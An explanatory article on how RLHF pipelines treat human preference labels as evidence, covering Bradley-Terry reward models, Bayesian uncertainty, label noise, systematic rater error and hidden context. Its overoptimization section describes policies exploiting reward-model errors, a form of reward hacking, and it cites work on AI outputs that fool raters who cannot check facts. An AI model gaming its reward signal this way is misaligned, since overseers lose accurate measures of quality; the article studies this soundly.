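# Reward-model uncertainty in RLHF: how far training pipelines treat human preferences as evidence

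## What does it mean to treat a preference label as evidence?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its responses. A pre-trained model continues a text in whatever way its training data make likely, including unhelpful and harmful ways. Rules for good answers are hard to write down, and writing an ideal answer for every prompt is too expensive. Comparing two answers is easier, so RLHF collects comparisons and turns them into a training signal. These choices are imperfect because raters hurry, misjudge facts and disagree with one another. A training pipeline can treat each choice as the standard the model has to meet or as noisy evidence of what people want.

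### From comparisons to a trained model

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a rater chose. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they are busy and let the professor cope. The rater picks the apology, which adds one label to the dataset.

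*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set out a three-step pipeline that later systems largely kept. The researchers started with a language model, the reference model, that they had already fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They then collected comparisons by showing raters a post and two summaries. The dataset they released contains 64,832 comparisons.

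The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that scores each response. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. Training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. It uses the Bradley-Terry assumption that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores. The absolute level of the scores therefore has no meaning, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted choices (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

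In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, which is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. The policy moves toward responses with high scores but pays for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt x and a response y, the quantity that it maximizes is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where r is the score, π the policy, π_ref the reference model and β a coefficient that sets the price. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and the whole term is the KL penalty. (It also has a reading as a piece of Bayesian inference.) Stiennon and colleagues give it two purposes. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those on which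 the reward model trained. The method worked well. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

### When the score and the quality part ways

A reward model is trained on a small sample of responses and extrapolates to score all others. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it finds both good responses and responses that the reward model overrates. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the learned reward still rises while real quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they optimized policies to varying degrees against an early reward model and asked human raters to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but harder optimization made them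 worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

Tracing such a curve in detail takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced human judgment with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which let them measure "true" quality at any point. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized against the smaller models using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

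The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that under best-of-n it follows d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). They chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000. More labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

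Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the method with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They asked how much improvement a given number of labels can support. In a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards, they proved that M comparisons and a KL divergence of K from the reference model can raise true reward by at most roughly the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the reference model doesn't raise this limit without more comparisons. In the experiments, the best gold score that each reward model could reach grew about as the square root of log M, although for the smallest model log M itself fitted almost as well.

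One weakness of the gold-reward method is that the gold model is itself a network trained to predict preferences, so these curves show how one network fails to imitate another. The labels from Gao and colleagues' gold model also had no noise, since the response with the higher gold score always won. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with random labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, and found the same pattern with a slightly looser fit.

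### A target or a clue

Overoptimization counts as success in training because the learned score is the objective's only standard. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a reward function written by a designer is an observation about what the designer wants, and that a system goes wrong when it treats the function as the definition. They imagine an engineer, Alice, who rewards a robot for reaching its destination quickly and for keeping to dirt paths instead of grass, but who never thinks of lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through lava, because the reward doesn't penalize it. If the robot instead treats the reward as an observation, it considers the conditions in which Alice chose it. In a world without lava, a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behavior, so her choice doesn't show whether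 she wants the robot to avoid lava. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava and, if it plans cautiously, goes around it.

A preference label can be read as a target or as evidence. Read as a target, "response A over response B" means that the model should learn to score A above B, then produce responses that score like A. Read as evidence, the label is partly caused by what the rater wants, but haste, a misread question or a bias toward long answers may also have contributed. Training then involves inferring what the rater wants from the label. Agreement rates support treating labels as evidence. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely, yet the raters agreed with the researchers on only 77% of comparisons. The researchers, who had set the task, agreed with each other on 73%. A second researcher would therefore have reversed about one in four of the first researcher's labels,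 so a single label can hardly define quality.

Fitting the reward model looks the same whether preference labels are treated as targets or as evidence. Zeng and colleagues describe it as the search for a reward function that makes the observed choices consistent with the preference model, which is compatible with both readings. The difference arises after fitting, because a finite set of labels leaves many reward functions that fit almost equally well. Any of these functions will do if the labels are targets, but treating the labels as evidence means that uncertainty about which function is right ought to affect what the system does.

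*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labels can play: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters make judgments on behalf of designers who don't have time to make them. Under evidence, raters report on something independent of the designers, which may be a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or a community's views, such as whether its members would find the answer offensive. Under authority, a representative group decides how the system should behave, and its decision is binding because of who made it. Bayesian reasoning also applies fairly easily to extension, where the unknown is what the designers want. It fits authority badly, because doubts about a vote concern its fairness rather than its accuracy as a measurement, and inference can't settle whether a vote was fair.

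### Two hypotheses and ten labels

Suppose a user wants either accuracy (hypothesis H1) or a confident tone (H2) from an assistant. Before any labels arrive, each hypothesis has probability 1/2. These initial probabilities are called the prior.

Now show the user two answers to a history question, one correct but hesitant, the other wrong but assured. A user who wants accuracy picks the correct answer three times in four. A user who wants confidence picks the assured answer three times in four. The remaining quarter covers slips. These numbers are the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. The posterior, or belief after combining the two, comes from multiplying prior by likelihood and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. If the user picks the correct answer, then

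P(H1 | label) = (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75

With more labels, the calculation is easier to follow in odds. Each choice of the correct answer multiplies the odds on H1 by three, and each choice of the assured answer divides them by three. Seven labels for the correct answer and three for the assured one leave a surplus of four, so the odds are 3⁴, or 81 to 1, which is a probability of 0.988. The three choices of the assured answer are unsurprising, since we would expect two or three in ten even under H1.

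If one answer is correct and assured and the other is wrong and hesitant, both hypotheses predict the same choice with the same probability, so even a thousand such labels leave the probability of H1 unchanged. A reward model trained only on these pairs could predict new labels of the same kind very well and still contain no information about which of the two qualities the user wants. Alice's robot likewise had no information about whether she wanted it to avoid lava.

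The example also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that comes from having too little data and that more data could remove, here the doubt between H1 and H2. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves, here the slips, which remain however many labels one collects. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, gives a standard way to split the two. The variance of the next label is the sum of an epistemic part, which is how much the expected label varies from one hypothesis to another, and an aleatoric part, which is the average variance within each hypothesis. For the next label on a pair where accuracy and confidence conflict, the parts are:

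| Labels so far | Probability of H1 | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| One for accuracy | 0.75 | 0.047 | 0.1875 |
| Seven for accuracy, three for confidence | 0.988 | 0.003 | 0.1875 |

Ten labels remove nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty but none of the aleatoric uncertainty. The next label is still almost as hard to predict as the first, so a system that measures only total uncertainty would register little change, even though it has learned nearly everything it could about what the user wants.

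### Five requirements

Treating preference labels fully as evidence requires a likelihood that describes how labels arise, a prior, a posterior that the system keeps instead of reducing to a point estimate, decisions that use the whole posterior, and continued updating in which the system chooses what to ask next. A training method can meet some of these requirements and fail others, so we can use them to assess how far it treats labels as evidence.

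The strength of a label as evidence depends on the likelihood. If the user picks in line with their wish only one and a half times as often as against it, the same ten labels raise the probability of H1 to 0.835 instead of 0.988. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a general model for many kinds of feedback: the person chooses from a set of options, the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward, and a coefficient expresses how reliably the person chooses. For two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. It makes an assumption about how people choose, but Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, describe many pipelines in which language models compare the responses. A likelihood built around human error may not suit those labels.

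A prior matters most when there are few labels. Someone who started at nine to one in favor of H2 would give H1 a probability of 0.25 after one label for accuracy, and 0.9 after the seven-to-three record. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a prior in its definition of the problem, a game in which a human and a machine share a reward. Only the human knows the reward, and the machine starts with a probability distribution over the possibilities.

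Jeon and colleagues write out the full posterior update but observe that it is often intractable, so researchers either approximate it or compute only the reward function that best fits the data. In the example, this point estimate is H1 after both one label and ten, so it loses the difference between posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.988. Standard reward models are point estimates in this sense, and *RewardUQ* criticizes them for neglecting the epistemic uncertainty that comes with a finite dataset. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes Bayesian reward models as learning a posterior distribution over the network's weights instead of a single set of weights.

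How the posterior changes a decision depends on the options. Suppose that after one label the assistant must choose between a hesitant, accurate answer, worth 1 under H1 and 0 under H2, and a compromise that is firm in tone and mostly accurate, worth 0.8 under both. An assistant that takes H1 as its point estimate gives the hesitant answer, but one that uses the posterior gives the compromise, because the hesitant answer is worth only 0.75 on average. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that maximizing expected reward under a distribution over reward functions is equivalent to planning with their mean, so a single averaged function would also have produced the compromise. The spread of the posterior starts to matter when a system has reason to avoid risk or can find out more before it acts.

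The expected benefit of another label can be calculated. If H1 has probability 0.75, another label on a conflicting pair will favor accuracy with probability 0.625, which would raise H1 to 0.9 and make the hesitant answer worth 0.9. Otherwise H1 falls to 0.5 and the compromise remains the best answer, at 0.8. The user gets 0.8625 on average instead of 0.8, so the question is worth asking if the burden of asking it is less than 0.0625. A system that has already settled on H1 would calculate no benefit from asking. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of comparisons as a problem of experimental design and reach a similar rule, that a comparison is informative when the two responses differ strongly in the features that determine the reward and the outcome is not close to certain.

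In its original form, RLHF trained several reward predictors and sent raters the comparisons on which the predictors disagreed most, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025). In *AssistanceZero*, however, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue that training for highly rated single responses discourages an assistant from hedging or asking the user for clarification. They instead train assistants in games where the payoff depends on the user's hidden goal rather than on ratings. Their assistant, which helps people build houses in Minecraft, at one point built the walls too high. When the user broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

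## What does a Bradley-Terry reward model infer from noisy labels?

Treating labels as evidence requires a likelihood, and most RLHF pipelines take theirs from the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses y1 and y2, the model sets

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into the probability that a rater picks y1. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater picks y1, so odds of three to one correspond to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10.

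### Scores with random noise

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry model in 1928 to rate chess players, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to derive it. The derivation that suits preference labels starts from the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of perception. In that theory, a person comparing two things perceives the strength of each with some random error and picks the one that seems stronger.

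In RLHF, a rater perceives r(A) + e_A for one response and r(B) + e_B for the other, and picks A when the first sum is larger. That happens when e_B − e_A is smaller than r(A) − r(B), so the probability depends on the distribution of the errors. Thurstone assumed a normal distribution. If the errors are instead independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, their difference follows the logistic distribution and the probability is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)). The normal and Gumbel assumptions usually lead to very similar fits.

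The Bradley-Terry model's other assumptions matter more. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell them out for RLHF: every response has a fixed true score, each rater sees that score through a personal bias, and the differences between biases follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the quality of each response as a random variable and shows that Bradley-Terry is the special case in which the quality of every response follows a Gumbel distribution of the same shape, with only its position varying. The model therefore can't distinguish a response that all raters find mediocre from one that half of them love and half of them hate.

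The model also implies that odds multiply, because reward differences add. If raters prefer A to B by three to one and B to C by two to one, the model predicts that they prefer A to C by six to one, though real raters' preferences may not follow this pattern.

### How the fit absorbs contradictions

Training minimizes the average over all labels of

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. Minimizing it finds the scores that make the dataset most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from numerical features. If the score were a weighted sum of, say, length and politeness,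 training would fit the weights to the differences in those features between the two responses. A reward model does the same with features that a neural network computes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) shows that each label pushes the reward gap toward the rater's choice with a force of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the other's. This force equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so a label to which the model already gave a high probability hardly changes the gap. Suppose three raters pick A and one picks B. When A's reward is ln 3 higher than B's, the model predicts A with probability 0.75. The three labels for A each push A's reward up relative to B's with a force of 0.25, and the one label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.75, so the forces cancel.

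The fitted model's predicted share of choices thus equals the observed share. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the general result that minimizing the loss is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence between the observed choices and the predicted ones. Contradictory labels do no damage here, since the dissenting rater's choice is evidence that the reward gap is 1.10 rather than larger.

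### Three of four against 75 of 100

If 3 of 4 raters prefer A in one dataset and 75 of 100 do in another, the estimated gap is ln 3 in both. But the standard error, the typical size of the estimation error, is larger in the smaller dataset, because it equals 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n labels and an observed share p.

| Labels for A | Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval for the true share preferring A |
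|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 24% to 97% |
| 75 of 100 | 1.10 | 0.23 | 66% to 83% |

The approximation behind the intervals is rough for four labels, but an exact calculation gives a similar result. If every possible share is equally likely before the labels are seen, the probability that most raters prefer B is 0.19 after the small dataset and less than one in a million after the large one. A reward model that fits the labels exactly outputs a reward gap of 1.10 in both cases, so reinforcement learning receives the same reward.

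*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), a study of language model rankings, notes that repeating a comparison adds the same loss term again, so the comparison's influence on training grows in proportion to its number of labels. The network uses the same weights for all pairs, so when two pairs push those weights in different directions, a pair with 100 labels has 25 times the influence of a pair with four. After training, however, the score doesn't show how many labels it was based on.

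A prior changes this a little. Many pipelines use weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights toward zero during training. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This penalty is, up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior centered on zero, so minimizing the loss plus the penalty finds the peak, or mode, of the posterior. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which looks for the training pairs behind a reward model's biases, explicitly adopts this Bayesian reading, with a prior over the weights and the Bradley-Terry loss as the negative log-likelihood.

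With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 placed directly on the gap between A and B, the posterior mode is 0.51 for the small dataset and 1.04 for the large one, because the prior pulls the estimate closer to zero when there are fewer labels. But thousands of labels that split about 62 to 38 would also give a gap of 0.51, so you still can't tell from the score how much evidence produced it.

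In practice, weight decay also corresponds less closely to a Gaussian prior. Aouad and colleagues, for example, train with a weight decay of 0.001 and the optimizer AdamW, which shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of through the loss. They start from a pre-trained network and make a single pass over the data, so the resulting weights need not maximize any posterior. And a prior that favors small weights encodes a preference for simple functions rather than a considered belief about what people want.

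### One label per pair

Few RLHF datasets look like either row of the table. In a typical one, each response is compared only once, with one other response. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models. It had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, and each model had taken part in more than 26,000 on average.

With one label, the observed share is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.002 at 6. Without regularization, the best-fitting gap is therefore infinite. With the Gaussian prior from the example above, the same label gives a gap of 0.40. Hamilton and colleagues cite the general condition for finite estimates, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other.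 Isolated pairs with one label each don't meet this condition, because one item in each pair has no wins.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a single noisy label can ruin a policy. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. With probability 0.27, that one label favors the third response. Maximum likelihood then gives the third response an infinitely higher reward than the first, so a policy that maximizes the learned reward picks a response whose true reward is 0. The other 1,000 labels don't prevent this because they compare a different pair. Zhu and colleagues attribute both overfitting and overoptimization to such uneven coverage. To fix this, they gradually replace the labels with the model's own predictions, which keeps the learned reward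 gaps small for rarely compared pairs.

Their example gives every response its own free score. A neural network has to compute scores from shared features, so its evidence about a pair comes mostly from other pairs that it represents similarly. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is a smooth function of those features, the fitted reward approaches it up to an additive constant as the number of comparisons grows. Sharing features doesn't fully remove the problem, though. Zhu and colleagues cite OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which found that a reward model's loss on unseen comparisons can rise after a single pass through the training data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) reports severe overfitting in much simpler versions of the model when players have few recorded matches. It improves the ranking in most cases with a variant that treats two players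 as tied when the data can't separate them.

### What more labels cannot settle

Preference labels can't determine the absolute level of a Bradley-Terry model's scores, however many labels are collected. Each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so adding a separate constant c(x) to the scores for each prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. If two answers to a medical question score 5 and 4 under one reward function and −20 and −21 under another, both functions predict the same choices. The labels therefore can't establish whether both answers are good or both are dangerous. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood is the same for all values of c(x), so the posterior over c(x) equals the prior.

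Adding a constant to every score for a prompt is harmless when training a policy, because the policy only chooses among responses to that prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model, relies on this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows that the reward implied by a policy contains a term for each prompt that would take a great deal of computation, and that this term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The constant does matter when someone uses a score on its own, for instance to block every answer below some threshold. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley-Terry scores for this reason and adds labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to anchor them.

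Comparisons between responses to different prompts would also determine the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid them. They prove that if rewards within each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak, cross-prompt labels are more accurate on average, because the reward gaps between the compared responses are larger. They assume that a rater can compare a recipe with a legal summary as reliably as two recipes.

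The labels also don't determine the unit of the score. A 75% preference may come from careful raters who see a small difference in quality or from careless raters who see a large one. The standard model fixes the noise at one unit, so doubling the raters' noise halves every fitted gap. Sun and colleagues argue that only the order of the scores matters for choosing the best response, which is true for best-of-n sampling. Under a KL penalty, however, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β), so the size of the gaps also matters. Noisier raters therefore lead to a policy closer to the reference model at the same β. The pipeline thus responds to aleatoric uncertainty, but it doesn't respond to epistemic uncertainty in this way, since 4 labels and 100 labels with the same split give the same gap.

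### When no scores fit the choices

Everything so far assumes that raters choose as the formula predicts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, instead start with how often each response wins when a given pair appears, and ask whether any set of scores could reproduce those frequencies. Such scores exist exactly when the odds of y beating y′ equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) for some positive function h.

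Pukdee and colleagues also connect this condition on the odds to how people build datasets. A Bradley-Terry model always fits if the chosen and rejected responses are statistically independent given the prompt, as when one generator supplies good answers and another supplies bad ones. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between how often it appears as chosen and how often it appears as rejected. Conversely, any preferences that fit the model could have come from such a process. The responses are no longer independent if someone wrote each good one by editing the bad one. Pukdee and colleagues treat that as a warning sign rather than proof of a bad fit, since some dependent datasets still satisfy the condition.

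Training returns scores even when no scores can exactly match the raters' choice probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence from the raters' true choice probabilities to the predicted ones, with each compared pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Minimizing the loss therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the raters' preferences by this measure.

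A small cycle illustrates the projection. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by three to one. Raheja and Pochhi note that such cycles arise when different qualities dominate different comparisons. If all three pairs appear equally often, the closest model gives A, B and C the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. More labels would reduce the uncertainty in these estimates without correcting them. If A and B are instead compared ten times as often as each of the other pairs, the same preferences produce a model that predicts 71% of raters prefer A to B and 61% prefer A to C, although three in four prefer C to A.

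Pukdee and colleagues checked the result with artificial data. They trained one network on choices that fit a Bradley-Terry model and another on choices that didn't, using two sets of choices with the same projection. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, both networks approached the same scores. The average error in predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the first network but was still 6.6 points for the second.

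### Margin and connectivity

Even when suitable scores exist, learning them takes far fewer labels on some datasets than on others. Pukdee and colleagues derive a bound on accuracy that depends on margin and connectivity. The margin is the gap between the true scores of two responses. A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating this gap is smaller than the margin, so a wider margin allows a larger error. If raters labeled a single pair repeatedly, a true gap of 1.10 would be two standard errors from zero after about 18 labels, while a gap of 0.1 would need about 1,600.

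Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs of responses distinguish between candidate reward functions. For any two candidates, Pukdee and colleagues divide the functions' disagreement on the compared pairs by their disagreement on the responses that matter at test time. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio over all pairs of candidates, and their bound on the squared error scales inversely with connectivity. Connectivity is zero if every comparison is between a correct, confident answer and a wrong, hesitant one, because those comparisons can't show whether people prefer accuracy or a confident tone.

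To test this on real labels, they trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. All four used the same frozen features from an 8-billion-parameter language model and were tested on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions.

| Training dataset | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
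| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrate on safety, have wide margins but low connectivity to the test set. Models trained on them do worse than models trained on SHP, which has the narrowest margins and the highest connectivity. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and training on HH-RLHF gives no better accuracy than training on PKU-SafeRLHF, despite almost four times the connectivity. Training on UltraFeedback also has the advantage of matching the test set. In the artificial experiments, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but not always good when it was high.

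### A third of the labels reversed

The scaling study by Aouad and colleagues shows how well a network learns from noisy labels when it can't average repeated labels on the same pair. Their full dataset contains 300 separate pairs for each of 1,000 prompts, with one label per pair. For the noisy version, they drew each label at random, using the Bradley-Terry probability given by the gold model's scores. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Sun and colleagues calculate a similar share, 32.5%, for normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of one unit within each prompt.

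Even when Bradley-Terry noise reverses a third of the labels, most of the reversals occur in pairs where the worse response is nearly as good. The noise reverses 45% of labels when the two rewards differ by 0.2, but only 5% when they differ by 3.

The noisy and noiseless runs used the same initial weights, order of comparisons and test responses. With best-of-n sampling, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score for the smallest reward model without noise and 95.1% with it. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, it explained 98.9% without noise and 96.3% with it. Under noise, log M fitted the smallest model's scores slightly better than its square root did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

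In theory, the pattern should hold under noise. Aouad and colleagues prove the same upper limit on improvement with and without noise, and show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of it. With noisy labels, that factor depends on the size of the noise relative to the spread of rewards. Their proof compares every response in a fixed set with every other and ranks each by its share of wins, so random errors cancel as the set grows. The experiment had no such repetition, so errors had to cancel across different responses through the network's shared weights. Aouad and colleagues suggest that this takes more comparisons, which would explain the looser fit.

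These fits describe the curve's shape but not its height, so noise could lower every point without affecting the fit. Each point is also the peak of the gold score over many values of n, and finding that peak requires the gold model. A developer with only noisy labels couldn't tell at which n to stop. The proof uses the posterior mean of each response's reward, whereas the trained reward models are point estimates. Most importantly, the noise was drawn independently for each label from the same formula that the reward models assume. Collecting more labels would not cancel out errors that many raters share, such as a preference for long answers.

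## What happens when label errors are systematic or raters differ?

Random label errors push the fitted reward both up and down, but an error that many raters share pushes it in the same direction every time, so extra labels only add confidence in a wrong answer. Bayesian inference doesn't prevent this if its likelihood omits the shared error.

### Raters who can't always check the facts

Suppose response A is correct but hedged and response B is wrong but confident. Raters can check the facts 40% of the time, and then they choose the correct response 90% of the time. Otherwise they go by tone and choose the confident response 80% of the time. The share of labels for A is

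0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

A Bradley-Terry model converts this share into a reward gap of ln(0.48/0.52), or −0.08, and so ranks B slightly above A. If every possible share is considered equally likely at the start, 100 labels with this split give a 65% probability that most raters choose B. The probability rises to 90% with 1,000 labels and exceeds 99.99% with 10,000. Most raters do choose B, so this belief is correct about their choices, but it becomes a mistake when the pipeline treats the reward as a measure of quality.

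If the raters who couldn't check the facts had chosen at random, A would have won 66% of the labels and ranked first, because their errors wouldn't have favored the confident answer.

The same labels support a different conclusion when the likelihood includes the checking step. If B were the correct response, A would win only 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 16%, of the time. Each label for A multiplies the odds that A is correct by 3 (0.48/0.16), and each label for B multiplies them by 0.62 (0.52/0.84). Starting from even odds, 12 labels for A and 13 for B raise the odds that A is correct to about 1,000 to 1, because a response that was both correct and confident would have beaten A by much more than one vote.

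A developer can't tell from the labels alone how often raters check. Raters who check 5% of the time and otherwise choose at random would also pick A 48% of the time if B were correct. If the developer knew that unchecked choices favor confidence by exactly 80%, they could work out the checking rate from the split, but normally both numbers are unknown. Test pairs with known answers could supply them, provided that raters check those pairs as often as the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that, more generally, an algorithm can't use people's choices to learn both what they value and how they choose without further assumptions.

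Some reward models include a model of the judging process. In *VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the reward depends on two sets of hidden variables: the weights a rater gives to goals such as safety and helpfulness for a particular prompt, and features of the response such as coherence. Training infers a distribution over both. This models what raters care about but has no term for a rater who failed to check. The method also learns from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4, so the judging process it recovers there isn't a human one.

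### Hidden context and Borda count

Raters may also want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. Its example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students.

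For example, suppose an answer that omits the grant is worth 0 to every user. Mentioning the grant lowers the answer's value by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. The answer that mentions the grant is worth 1.2 on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so its Bradley-Terry score is 1.39 lower than that of the answer that omits it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard fitting ranks three or more responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The proof assumes unlimited labels, a separate score for each response and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, conditions that real datasets only approximate.

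Borda count can rank a response first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% against each of the others, so its count is 0.6. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its count is 0.7 and it ranks first. The Bradley-Terry model that best fits these choices predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. Without C in the dataset, A would rank first. A can also have the highest average value. If the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0 and the smaller group values them at 0, 2 and 1, the averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4.

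The fitted ranking matches average value when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response. In other cases, Borda count tends to underweight strong preferences, because a rater who cares strongly still has only one vote per comparison. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Underweighting strong preferences harms the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, which may be desirable.

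They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons. In their model, a rater in a given context always picks the preferred response, so a mild preference and a strong one produce the same label. Skipping the reward model doesn't help, since *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO also follows Borda count.

### Scores with a spread

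As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that output a distribution over scores for each response. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, the categorical model, outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of score levels. In both, the spread estimates how much a response's value varies with hidden context. It needn't shrink as labels accumulate, so it measures aleatoric rather than epistemic uncertainty, although recording the context would remove part of it.

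They tested the method on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models trained on the combined data had no information about which goal applied to which pair. In the mean-and-variance model, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when trained only on helpfulness labels and 77% when trained only on harmlessness labels. On the combined data they explained 53%, so the method detected the conflict between the two goals.

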